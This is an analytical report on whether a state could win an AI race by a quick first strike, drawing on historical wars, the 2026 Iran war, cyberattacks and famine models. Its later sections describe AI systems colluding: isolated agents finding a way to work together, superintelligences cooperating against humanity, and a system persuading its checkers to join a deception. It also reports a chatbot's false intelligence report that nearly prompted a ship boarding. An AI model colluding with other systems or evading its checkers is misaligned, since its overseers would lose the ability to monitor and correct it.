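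Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941 killed about 2,400 Americans and sank or damaged all eight battleships in the harbour. But the American aircraft carriers were at sea, and the Japanese pilots left the fuel tanks and repair yards intact. Six of the battleships later returned to service. In June 1942, American carriers sank four Japanese carriers at Midway, and American shipyards then produced new ships far faster than Japan could.

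Egypt and the United States differed mostly in what each could do in the weeks after being attacked. Egypt's army was exposed in the desert, where Israel could reach it by land at once. American factories were thousands of miles beyond Japan's reach, so Japan had no second step that could finish the war. It was relying on Americans to decide that the war wasn't worth fighting, but the attack made them far more willing to fight.

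A's success would likewise depend on what it could do while B's computers were down. If it could destroy B's missiles and data centres before they recovered, its position would be like Israel's. If the attack only delayed and enraged B, A's position would be closer to Japan's, though A, unlike Japan, would start with the stronger economy.

### How rarely fear of attack has started wars

Pre-emptive wars have been rare, although Schelling's example of the nervous householder suggests they should be fairly common. In *Exploding the Powder Keg Myth* (1995), the political scientist Dan Reiter found only three among the 67 wars between states from 1816 to 1980: the First World War, China's intervention in Korea in 1950, and the 1967 war. He counted a war as pre-emptive if it broke out mainly because the attacker believed it would soon come under attack itself.

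Even these three cases are disputed. Historians disagree about how much German leaders in 1914 feared an imminent attack and how much they wanted a war while they could win it. Some also doubt that Egypt intended to attack in 1967. If they are right, there were fewer than three.

China's intervention in Korea shows that a superior weapon does not always frighten off a weaker state. In late 1950, the United States had about 300 atomic bombs and China had none. American-led forces were approaching the Chinese border, and Chinese leaders feared that they would not stop there. China's army attacked by surprise, drove them out of North Korea within weeks and captured Seoul in January 1951. The American-led forces retook the city in March. The war continued until an armistice in July 1953, with the front line close to the original border.

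Reiter argues that the number is low partly because a state that attacks first looks like the aggressor and may lose political support it needs. On the morning of 6 October 1973, Israel again had to decide whether to strike first, after a reliable warning that Egypt and Syria were about to attack. Prime Minister Golda Meir refused her military chief's request for a pre-emptive air strike, largely because she wanted to be sure of American help. Israel suffered heavy losses in the first days but survived.

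Meir could choose to wait because Israel did not expect the first blow to destroy it. If B's leaders thought A's first strike would leave them unable to retaliate, they could not risk waiting to avoid blame for starting the war.

Reiter's figure is also a share of wars, not the chance that a frightened government will attack. If leaders seriously feared an imminent attack in 30 crises during those years, three wars would mean that such fear led to war 10 percent of the time. If there were 300 such crises, the rate would be 1 percent. A 10 percent risk per crisis would be alarming if an AI race produced one crisis a year.

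Preventive wars have been more common than preemptive ones. Japan's leaders in 1941 thought time was against them, though they did not think an American attack was days away. Reiter's result is therefore reassuring about a war that starts through mutual alarm, but much less so about B's reason to attack before it falls too far behind.

### Ukraine's recovery and the race to adapt

About an hour before Russian troops invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, hackers disabled much of Viasat's KA-SAT satellite internet service, which the Ukrainian military used. According to Viasat, they got in through a misconfigured remote-access device and reached the part of the network that manages customers' modems. From there they sent commands that made tens of thousands of modems overwrite their own memory. The United States, Britain and the European Union blamed Russia for the attack.

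Viktor Zhora, a senior Ukrainian cybersecurity official, at first called the Viasat outage a huge loss of communications. He later explained that the army had used the satellite service mainly as a backup to its land lines. Starlink terminals, which use a different satellite network, began arriving within days, and Viasat sent out replacement modems over the following weeks. By early April, Russian forces had retreated from around Kyiv.

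Russia had struck only one of several networks, and the others kept working. Weisiger observes that cyberattacks have never disabled a whole society as people once feared, even in Ukraine, where Russia is a capable and highly motivated attacker. An AI that could find flaws in every network at once might do what Russia could not, so Russia's failure is weaker evidence about superintelligence than about human hackers.

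Both sides then had to keep adapting. When small drones became common, each side jammed the other's radio signals and hung nets over roads and trenches. Drone makers responded by changing frequencies and, from 2024, by connecting some drones to their operators with long fibre-optic cables, which jammers can't block. Other drones use onboard AI to steer the last part of the flight after the signal is lost. Each change helped for a while, until the enemy copied it or found a way to counter it.

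Precision weapons went through the same cycle. In 2024, The Washington Post reported on confidential Ukrainian assessments of Excalibur, an American GPS-guided artillery shell. Its success rate fell to less than 10 percent over several months as Russia learned to defeat it by jamming.

The number of drones mattered as well as their quality. In *Meatgrinder*, Watling and Reynolds (2023) estimated that Ukraine was losing about 10,000 drones a month. At that rate, an army that started with 30,000 superior new drones would run out in three months unless its factories replaced the losses. Weisiger also expects advanced AI to make well-supplied defensive positions even harder to attack. Concentrated troops are easy targets, so armies now spread out, hide and give up ground slowly. AI that makes open ground more dangerous would help whichever side can stay in place.

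In June 2025, Ukraine attacked part of Russia's nuclear forces without using nuclear weapons. Its agents hid 117 drones in trucks, drove them close to several airfields and launched them at parked bombers. Ukraine claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, while American officials thought it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps ten of them. Ukraine said it had spent about a year and a half preparing.

The operation was very successful, but it came nowhere near disarming Russia. Parked bombers are among the easiest nuclear targets, yet most of Russia's survived, as did its submarines and missiles. Russia did not respond with nuclear weapons, which suggests that some limited attacks on nuclear forces are possible without nuclear retaliation. But a government that believed the attack was the start of a full disarming strike might have reacted very differently.

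The Ukrainian cases mostly support the people who expect a long contest, but they provide little evidence about a lead that A could exploit within days.

### The strike that killed Iran's leader

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. The opening strikes killed Supreme Leader Ali Khamenei and many other senior officials and commanders, according to ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026). The attacks also hit military forces and installations. President Donald Trump and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu indicated that they wanted to bring down the regime and urged Iranians to take over the government once the attacks had weakened it.

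The decapitation strike was about as successful as anyone could have hoped, but the regime survived. An interim council took charge the next day, and on 8 March Khamenei's son Mojtaba became supreme leader. Iran fired missiles and drones at Israel, American bases and Arab countries. It also closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow sea route out of the Persian Gulf.

The most intense fighting lasted 39 days, until a ceasefire on 8 April. The United States then blockaded Iranian ports. According to Al Bawaba's *US-Iran ceasefire expires today* (2026), the two governments signed a memorandum in June meant to end the war, but its 60-day ceasefire held for little more than a week. They were fighting again by 8 July.

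In November, ABC News reported that talks had stalled and both sides were still exchanging strikes, though less intensely than at the start. Trump declared the war "effectively over" that month. The New Arab's *Is the Iran war really 'effectively over', as Trump says?* noted that attacks on ships had reached a record in October and that American forces had just bombed Iranian launch sites on an island in the strait. According to ABP Live's *US-Iran War*, Ian Kelly, a former American ambassador, called the situation a "virtual ceasefire" with the main issues still unsettled.

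The war therefore lasted either 39 days or more than eight months with no settlement, depending on what counts as its end, and the first strike did not decide it in either case.

Iran stayed in the contest with fairly simple weapons. It could make the strait dangerous with mines, drones and missiles fired from the shore, without defeating the American navy. Politics also helped Iran. Kelly thought Iran was waiting to see whether the US Congress would limit money for the war, after elections in which Trump's party lost badly. The New Arab reports that Trump and his senior officials accepted the war was partly to blame for the election defeat. Iran was running short of resources too, so the delay hurt both sides.

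AI's contribution is much harder to determine. The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report* quotes Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, promising that the military was using "every tool of AI" against Iran. That does not establish how many targets AI selected, how many of those selections were wrong, or whether the attackers would have found Khamenei without it. American and Israeli intelligence services had been watching Iran's leaders for many years.

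The American military has been working on AI for targeting since 2017, when it started Project Maven. The journalist Katrina Manson explains, in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment, that Maven's first chief chose computer vision, software that recognises objects in images, to demonstrate the future of war. The 2026 war came nine years later, so even for a well-funded military with a strong technology industry behind it, adoption took far longer than the months-long leads people now discuss.

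Of recent wars, the war against Iran comes closest to the opening move that believers in a quick victory describe. The attackers had much better technology and excellent intelligence, and they killed Iran's leader on the first day, but they could not gain control of the country. A superintelligence might also have found the mines, the launchers and the new leader, but it would have had to do so quickly, while Iran was already hiding what it had left. If Iran had been able to retaliate with nuclear weapons, the attackers could not have risked leaving so much of its force intact.

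### A false report about a Chinese ship

During the same war, an error by an AI system may have brought American forces close to a clash with China. On 18 September, CNN published *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026), which described an intelligence report that had circulated across the US military in the spring. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme.

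The Indian Express's *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war* relays CNN's account of how this happened. An analyst at Special Operations Command gave a chatbot classified intercepts and public information, including details from the ship's manifest. The chatbot wrongly identified the cargo as nuclear components. The analyst then used AI again to write this up as an intelligence report, which went out to the rest of the military. Officials discovered the chatbot's role only when they looked more closely at the intelligence, just before the operation was due to begin.

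According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four people told CNN that the US military had moved to intercept a Chinese ship. Two sources said armed personnel were preparing to board it, and two said aircraft were already in the air. One source called the AI-generated report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not find out what the ship was really carrying or whether the chatbot involved was a commercial product.

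Biddle (2026) argues in The Intercept article *AI Almost Started a U.S.–China War — and No One Seems to Care* that the incident could have led to human extinction. His article and the other outlets' coverage rely on CNN's reporting, so the many headlines all depend on one group of anonymous sources. The Defense Department neither confirmed nor denied the story, telling The Daily Beast (*Pentagon Pete’s AI Strategy Almost Started War With China*) that it does not comment on specific intelligence reports or alleged operations.

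The preparations to intercept the ship seem fairly well supported, since several people described them. The danger of war is more speculative, because China would have had to respond to the boarding with force and both governments would then have had to keep escalating. A similar mistake in 1993 infuriated China but led to no fighting. American officials insisted that a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, was taking chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. After weeks of argument, inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. The risk was probably higher in 2026, because American forces were preparing to board without China's agreement and during a war.

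People made every decision in this case, and other people caught the mistake. Nobody wanted to strike first for fear of striking second. AI quickly produced a false claim and helped put it in a form that officials trusted. The Daily Beast quotes one source as saying that AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster". Officials also told CNN that AI use was putting pressure on analysts to work faster, and that the military had no single set of rules for checking AI output.

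The same weakness would affect a disarming strike. A's leaders would be relying on an AI's analysis of where B's submarines were, and the report might look as convincing as the one about the ship. Officials still had time to go back to the original intelligence in the spring of 2026, but A's officials might not have time to do so if B's submarines were about to move.

### Less famous strikes and larger gaps

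People remember Pearl Harbor and Israel's 1967 air strikes because they were dramatic. A list of famous surprise attacks will therefore include too many that worked brilliantly at first, and anyone who relied on it would greatly overestimate the chance that such an attack would succeed. On 22 September 1980, Iraq tried to copy Israel's success by bombing Iranian airfields, but most of the Iranian planes were safe in concrete shelters, and Iran's air force struck back the next day. The war lasted almost eight years.

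A longer list would still be biased, because it would leave out the attacks that leaders considered and rejected. Leaders may have rejected the attacks least likely to succeed, so the strikes that took place may overstate how well first strikes work in general.

The cases also involve gaps in capability far smaller than the one between humans and a superintelligence. In the 1991 Gulf War, the example Aschenbrenner used, the coalition won in six weeks, but it had chosen to fight only for Kuwait, and Saddam Hussein stayed in power for another 12 years. The result is good evidence about how a battle goes when one side is decades ahead, but little evidence about whether the coalition could have imposed its will on all of Iraq, since it didn't try.

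Colonial wars had larger gaps in weaponry. At Omdurman in Sudan in September 1898, an Anglo-Egyptian army with machine guns, artillery and gunboats faced a Sudanese army about twice its size, armed largely with spears, swords and older rifles. The battle lasted a morning. The Anglo-Egyptian side lost about 50 men, while more than 10,000 Sudanese died, and the state they were defending collapsed. The result is much closer to what the dominance doctrine predicts, and it suggests that an army with good enough weapons can defeat a larger, courageous one that lacks them.

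The battle of Omdurman was won in a morning, but the campaign leading to it had begun in March 1896. The army first had to build a railway across the desert to bring its guns within range. Unlike the Sudanese, who had no way to attack Britain in the meantime, a nuclear-armed B could attack its opponent during such a buildup.

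## What a drawn-out conflict does to bystanders and populations

If a rival survives a first strike and fights on, the war also harms bystanders for longer, because they share computer networks, data centres and food markets with the countries fighting it. Some harm of this kind has already happened, but the worst, famine after a nuclear war, has only been simulated on computers. Years of competition could also do harm without any fighting.

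### Malware that spread beyond its target

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya began wrecking computers across Ukraine. The United States and Britain blamed Russia, which denied it. Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, explain that the attackers got in through M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many Ukrainian firms used to report their taxes. NotPetya then spread between computers without human help, using EternalBlue, a tool that hackers had leaked from the US National Security Agency. Microsoft had already issued a patch, but NotPetya could take passwords from the memory of a single unpatched computer and use them to get into patched ones. It encrypted hard drives and demanded a ransom, but the attackers kept no record of the decryption codes, so victims who paid could not get their files back.

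In *NotPetya (2017)*, an entry in a guide to international cyber law, Minárik puts 80 percent of the affected systems in Ukraine, where radiation monitoring at Chernobyl went offline. He notes that the malware was supposed to spread only through internal networks, probably to keep it on target. But multinational companies' internal networks cross borders, and NotPetya reached more than 60 other countries, including Russia. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs. Merck, an American drug maker, had to borrow vaccines from the US emergency stockpile, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

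The usual damage estimate of more than $10 billion comes from a White House assessment that Tom Bossert, a former homeland security adviser, confirmed to Wired in 2018. The official statement that February mentioned only "billions of dollars in damage" (Insurance Journal, 2018). Crosignani and colleagues counted about $1.8 billion in reported losses at eight large companies outside Ukraine and Russia. They estimated that these companies' customers lost another $7.3 billion in profits, with the worst losses among customers that had few other suppliers.

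Tom Johansmeyer, who studies cyber insurance, thinks people exaggerate the danger. In an essay for the Irregular Warfare Initiative, he attributes about $4.9 billion of the damage to particular victims and argues that the world "easily absorbed" the full $10 billion. He puts Ukraine's share at $560 million, or 0.5 percent of its GDP. In *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks*, he traces that percentage to Ukraine's finance minister, who offered it as his "boldest assumption".

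He is right that no economy came close to collapse, since $10 billion was only about 0.01 percent of world output. But his tally of known victims leaves out most of the customers' losses. Competitors may have gained some of what those customers lost, so the losses can't simply be added to the world total, but they still hurt the firms that bore them.

Financial losses also leave out the harm to patients. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged*, which summarises an indictment, a Pennsylvania health system with two hospitals lost the use of its surgery, cardiology and radiology computers for about a week. These are prosecutors' allegations, and they don't cover whether anyone died as a result.

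NotPetya followed fixed instructions. An AI agent that could look for new flaws as it went would be harder to contain, and in AISI's tests models have already devised their own ways through a hardened network. AI could also make an attack more precise, for example by checking whose computer it was on before doing any damage. An attacker would have to want that precision, though, and Russia appears to have accepted damage even to its own companies.

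### Strikes on shared data centres

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, drones damaged three Amazon data centres in the Gulf. Amazon said that drones "directly struck" two sites in the United Arab Emirates and that another landed near a site in Bahrain (Chan, 2026, *Iran's revenge*, Associated Press). According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, Iran confirmed it had targeted Amazon, and the Uptime Institute called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of that size.

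The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports that the strikes disrupted about 60 Amazon services. The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*), so they reached bank customers who had no part in the war.

Amazon divides each of its regions into at least three zones, physically separate but within 100 kilometres of one another. If one data centre fails, others take over its work. This protects very well against independent accidents. If each of three zones had a 0.1 percent chance of being down on a given day, exactly two would be down together about once in 900 years. But an attacker can choose to hit several zones at once, and the Iranian strikes knocked out two of the three in the Emirates.

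Chan describes the disruption as localised and limited, unlike earlier software failures that had caused outages around the world. Amazon advised customers to move their work to other regions, which is good advice as long as those regions are safe and have spare capacity. In a war between A and B, each would have reason to attack the other's data centres in several regions at once, as some of the sabotage proposals already describe, and the spare capacity might run out.

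A hospital that rents space in a data centre usually can't tell whether the machines next to its own are running a military AI. The laws of war can permit an attack on a civilian building that contributes effectively to military action, provided the expected harm to civilians isn't excessive. As armies and civilians come to rely more on the same computers, commanders will have to make that judgement more often, and civilians will be more exposed to their mistakes.

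### Drones and automated targeting near civilians

At least 372 civilians were killed and 1,981 injured in Ukraine in October 2026, 95 percent more casualties than in October 2025, according to the UN Human Rights Monitoring Mission in Ukraine's *Protection of Civilians in Armed Conflict* (2026). Since February 2022, 17,994 have been killed and 57,854 injured, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *At least 372 civilians killed in Russian attacks on Ukraine in Oct* (2026). The table gives the October figures by weapon, from a Bulgarian news report, *Кървав октомври 2026 г. 95% повече убити цивилни в Украйна* (2026), with the remainder in the last row.

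| Weapon | Killed | Injured | Share of casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-range missiles and drones | 177 | 1,108 | 55% |
| Short-range drones | 68 | 380 | 19% |
| Glide bombs | 92 | 331 | 18% |
| Everything else | 35 | 162 | 8% |

These figures don't show how many people AI has killed. The UN sorts casualties by weapon, not by how much of the attack a machine controlled, and many short-range drones have a human pilot steering them by video. Glide bombs killed more people than short-range drones, though they caused fewer casualties overall, so the size of the explosion matters as well as the guidance. The totals are also minimums, because the UN could not check most of the Russian claims about deaths in Russia and in occupied territory.

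A long war can become more dangerous for civilians as it goes on. Civilian casualties in Ukraine from January to October 2026 were 63 percent higher than in the same months of 2025 and more than double those of 2024. Strikes on power stations spread the harm further. After an attack on 13–14 October, 600,000 people in Kyiv temporarily lost electricity, according to Interfax-Ukraine's *UN: civilian casualty toll in Ukraine remains at record high* (2026). Even a partial pause may help. Casualties from short-range drones fell from 562 in September, according to UA.News' *Russian shelling claimed the lives of 328 people in September* (2026), to 448 in October. The UN mission thinks a temporary local ceasefire may partly explain a fall in casualties in the Kherson region.

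More direct evidence about automated targeting comes from Gaza, where +972 Magazine reported in 2024 that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people as suspected militants. The magazine's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they knew that about 10 percent of the identifications were wrong and often spent around 20 seconds checking a target. If they were right about the error rate, the system wrongly marked as many as 3,700 people. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

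Better AI could lower that error rate, but it could also let an army attack many more targets. If AI halved the number of civilians killed per strike but tripled the number of strikes, civilian deaths would rise by half. A long war gives armies time both to improve their software and to build the weapons for more strikes.

### Famine far from the fighting

Nuclear war could harm bystanders on a far larger scale. Soot from burning cities could reach the stratosphere and block sunlight for years, because no rain falls there to wash it out. In *Global food insecurity and famine* (Nature Food, 2022), Lili Xia, Alan Robock and colleagues estimated the effect on food supplies. They ran a climate model for soot amounts from 5 to 150 million tonnes, fed the results into models of crops and fisheries, and worked out how many people each country could keep alive.

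In the smallest modeled war, India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of about the Hiroshima size, and 255 million people have no food by the end of the second year. In a larger war between them, with 500 bombs and 47 million tonnes of soot, about 2.5 billion people have no food. India and Pakistan together have roughly 1.6 billion people, so at least 900 million of those who starve would be in other countries. A war between the United States and Russia, with 150 million tonnes of soot, leaves more than 5 billion people without food.

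The main dispute is about how much soot would get that high. In 2018, Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the fires from a small India–Pakistan war and found that most of the soot stayed lower down, where rain would soon remove it. Robock and others replied that the simulated neighbourhood had too little fuel and that the simulation stopped too early. In 2020, Benjamin Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory found that the soot rose high enough to cool the planet for several years only when there was a lot to burn per square metre.

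Smoke from Canadian forest fires in 2017 rose into the stratosphere and stayed there for about eight months. This supports one step of the argument, that sunlight can heat dark smoke and lift it. But there was far less smoke than in any of Xia's scenarios, and it came from forests rather than cities.

Xia and colleagues also assume that countries stop trading food, but that people eat half of what farmers now feed to livestock. Governments that kept trading or quickly switched crops could save many people, while those that hoarded food or lost control of distribution might save fewer than the model predicts. The figures of 2.5 billion and 5 billion are therefore best read as what could happen if cities burned as Robock expects and cooperation collapsed, though even a tenth of the lower figure would be 250 million people.

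The amount of soot, and therefore the risk of famine, depends more on which targets are hit than on which side wins. The disarming strike that Pimpale describes might produce little soot, since many of its targets are far from cities. Retaliation against cities could produce much more. A single surviving submarine could carry twice as many warheads as are used in Xia's smallest scenario. A failed attempt at a quick victory could therefore cause a famine, which believers in a quick victory hope to avoid.

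### Competing for years without a war

Even if A and B never fight, they could harm other countries through the AI systems they rush into use. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper (Jackson, 2026), applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's idea of a "normal accident". In a complicated system whose parts depend closely on one another, small failures combine in ways nobody foresaw, and the damage spreads before anyone understands it. Perrow concluded that some accidents in such systems are inevitable, however good the safety devices are. Jackson argues that AI agents will make these accidents more common, because companies are adding fast and unpredictable software to systems that are already complicated. He cites a survey in which only one in five firms already using AI had mature rules for autonomous agents.

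Jackson compares AI accidents to fires and describes four possible futures. In the mildest, accidents are small and mostly hurt whoever caused them. In the second, larger accidents cancel out much of AI's benefit. In the third, the harm exceeds the benefit and spreads across industries and borders. In the worst, accidents and misuse harm everyone repeatedly, and even a country that has gained little from AI suffers from other countries' accidents. None of these futures includes human extinction, and he doesn't say how likely each one is.

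Jackson also argues that these costs could let the loser of the race overtake the winner. Suppose AI brings each country benefits of 100 a year and accidents cost the winner 98, leaving a gain of 2. If the runner-up starts five years later but has 5 percent lower accident costs, it gains 6.9 a year and overtakes the winner's total about two years after starting. If accidents cost the winner only 50, the runner-up needs 100 years to catch up. His argument is therefore strong only if AI turns out to be nearly as harmful as it is useful. It also depends on the winner not using its lead to stop the runner-up.

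Competition can also make accidents more likely. Rendall and colleagues warn of a race to the bottom, in which countries weaken safety rules because they fear falling behind. They quote the Trump administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers" to winning the AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly argues that a government rushing to build superintelligence might finish before it had adequate means of control. If control failed, people in every country would bear the risk, including those whose governments had never joined the race.

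Rivals are sometimes cautious despite the competition. OpenAI paused some of its training after the Hugging Face incident, although its competitors were still at work. But a pause of a few weeks sets a company back much less than a two-year pause would, and pausing after an accident doesn't help the people already harmed.

### When the fighters are AI systems

If AI systems became the main parties to a conflict, everyone could be harmed as a bystander. Rendall and colleagues point out that AIs able to copy themselves could become more powerful than people and far more numerous. Humans might then be like villagers living between two armies. An AI that wanted to cut off a rival's electricity would have little reason to spare the hospitals on the same grid unless someone had successfully trained it to care about them.

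People could also suffer without any fighting. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch imagined companies run by AI that trade mainly with one another. As they compete to grow, they gradually use up things that people need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen. None of them has to hate humans or plan to kill them. Critch argues that making each system obey its owner might not prevent this, because the harm comes from the competition between the companies.

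Yudkowsky thinks a peace agreement could be just as dangerous. In *AGI Ruin*, he considers 20 superintelligences with different goals and predicts that they would cooperate with each other but not with humanity. They might be able to check one another's promises by reading each other's code. Humans couldn't check that code or offer their own, so they couldn't take part. Something similar happened in 1884–85, when European governments met in Berlin to agree on rules for claiming territory in Africa. The agreement helped them avoid fighting each other, and no African ruler had a seat at the conference.

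The economist Robin Hanson is more hopeful. In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), he argued that people should care less about whether AIs share human values and more about whether AIs and humans live under the same laws. If AIs rely on property rights and contracts to keep the peace among themselves, taking everything from humans would weaken rules that protect the AIs too. Similarly, workers could vote to seize retirees' savings, but they would then have to worry about losing their own.

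Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced AI, reaches a related conclusion in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). He expects people to use many specialised systems rather than one all-powerful agent, and he thinks some can check the work of others. A system that planned to deceive people would have to persuade its checkers to join in. People could make this harder by using systems with different training and limiting communication between them.

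Hanson's argument depends on AIs being unable to keep one law for themselves and another for humans. The governments at the Berlin Conference did that, respecting each other's claims while taking other people's land. AIs also have no equivalent of the working person's worry, because they don't expect to become human. His view is most convincing while AIs still need people, as workers or as owners of things the AIs can't easily seize.

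The Hugging Face incident counts somewhat against Drexler's argument, because agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to work together. But they all came from one company, so the incident doesn't show that more varied systems would have cooperated. A balance among AIs would probably protect people best if several of the systems had the goal of protecting them. If none did, people would depend on a stalemate that the AIs could end whenever they found better terms.

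### A short conflict or a long one

The best argument for a quick victory is that it could end all these dangers at once. A winner with no rivals would have no reason to cut corners on safety, keep thousands of nuclear weapons ready or bomb anyone's power stations. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made a hopeful version of this case in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), which *The Manhattan Trap* quotes. He wanted a coalition of democracies to use AI for "robust military superiority", which might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the democracies' advantage at the end of the Cold War. Ukraine's rising casualties strengthen the argument, as does the Cold War, which spared American and Soviet cities while wars in Korea and Vietnam killed millions of people.

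The best argument for a long contest is that people can recover from many disasters but perhaps not from a bad ruler with a permanent decisive advantage. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI able to defeat foreign armies would give its controllers unprecedented power at home. Courts, elections and a free press work partly because a government needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers who can refuse to cooperate. A government whose AI did their work would need them much less. They think racing makes this worse, because a hurried, secret project gives the public no say in how the AI will be used. A surviving rival can at least take in refugees, publish what the other side hides and show people that another way of living is possible. But if the rival is itself a tyranny, its own people gain little from its survival.

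Whether a quick victory would do less harm than a long contest can depend on how long the winner rules. Suppose the contest would last 20 years and cause an average of 1 unit of harm a year, for a total of 20. A quick victory would cause 2 units during the fighting and carry a 30 percent chance of bad rule, each year of which would cause 1 unit. The expected harm from a quick victory is then 2 units plus 0.3 for each year that bad rule would last, so the long contest is less harmful only if bad rule would last more than 60 years.

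The risk of nuclear war changes the answer. If a nuclear war would cause harm of 500 and the long contest carries a 1 percent risk of one each year, the risk over 20 years is about 18 percent, which adds 91 to the contest's expected harm. Bad rule would then have to last more than 360 years for the long contest to be the better choice. But an attempt at a quick victory may fail, and it could also cause a nuclear war. If the chance of that is 20 percent, the attempt's expected harm rises by 100, and the threshold falls to about 30 years. Someone who expects an AI-backed government to last for centuries should then prefer the long contest.

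The numbers are invented, but they show which facts matter most. The case for a quick victory would be stronger with proof that a disarming strike would work almost every time, or with evidence that nuclear war becomes more likely each year the rivalry lasts or that outsiders could remove a winner who abused its power. Better hotlines, safer nuclear forces and falling accident rates would strengthen the case for a long contest. Evidence that the winner couldn't control its own AI would weaken the case for a quick victory more than anything else, because then no human government would have won.

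People outside A and B have little influence over which of these outcomes occurs, but they can reduce some of the damage. A country that stores food, keeps copies of its hospital records outside the cloud and can run its power grid by hand would lose less in a long contest. Jackson argues that such preparations could be relatively cheap for countries that haven't spent heavily on the race. The preparations would be much less useful against a winner that nobody could resist, so bystander countries have their own reason to want neither side to gain a decisive advantage.
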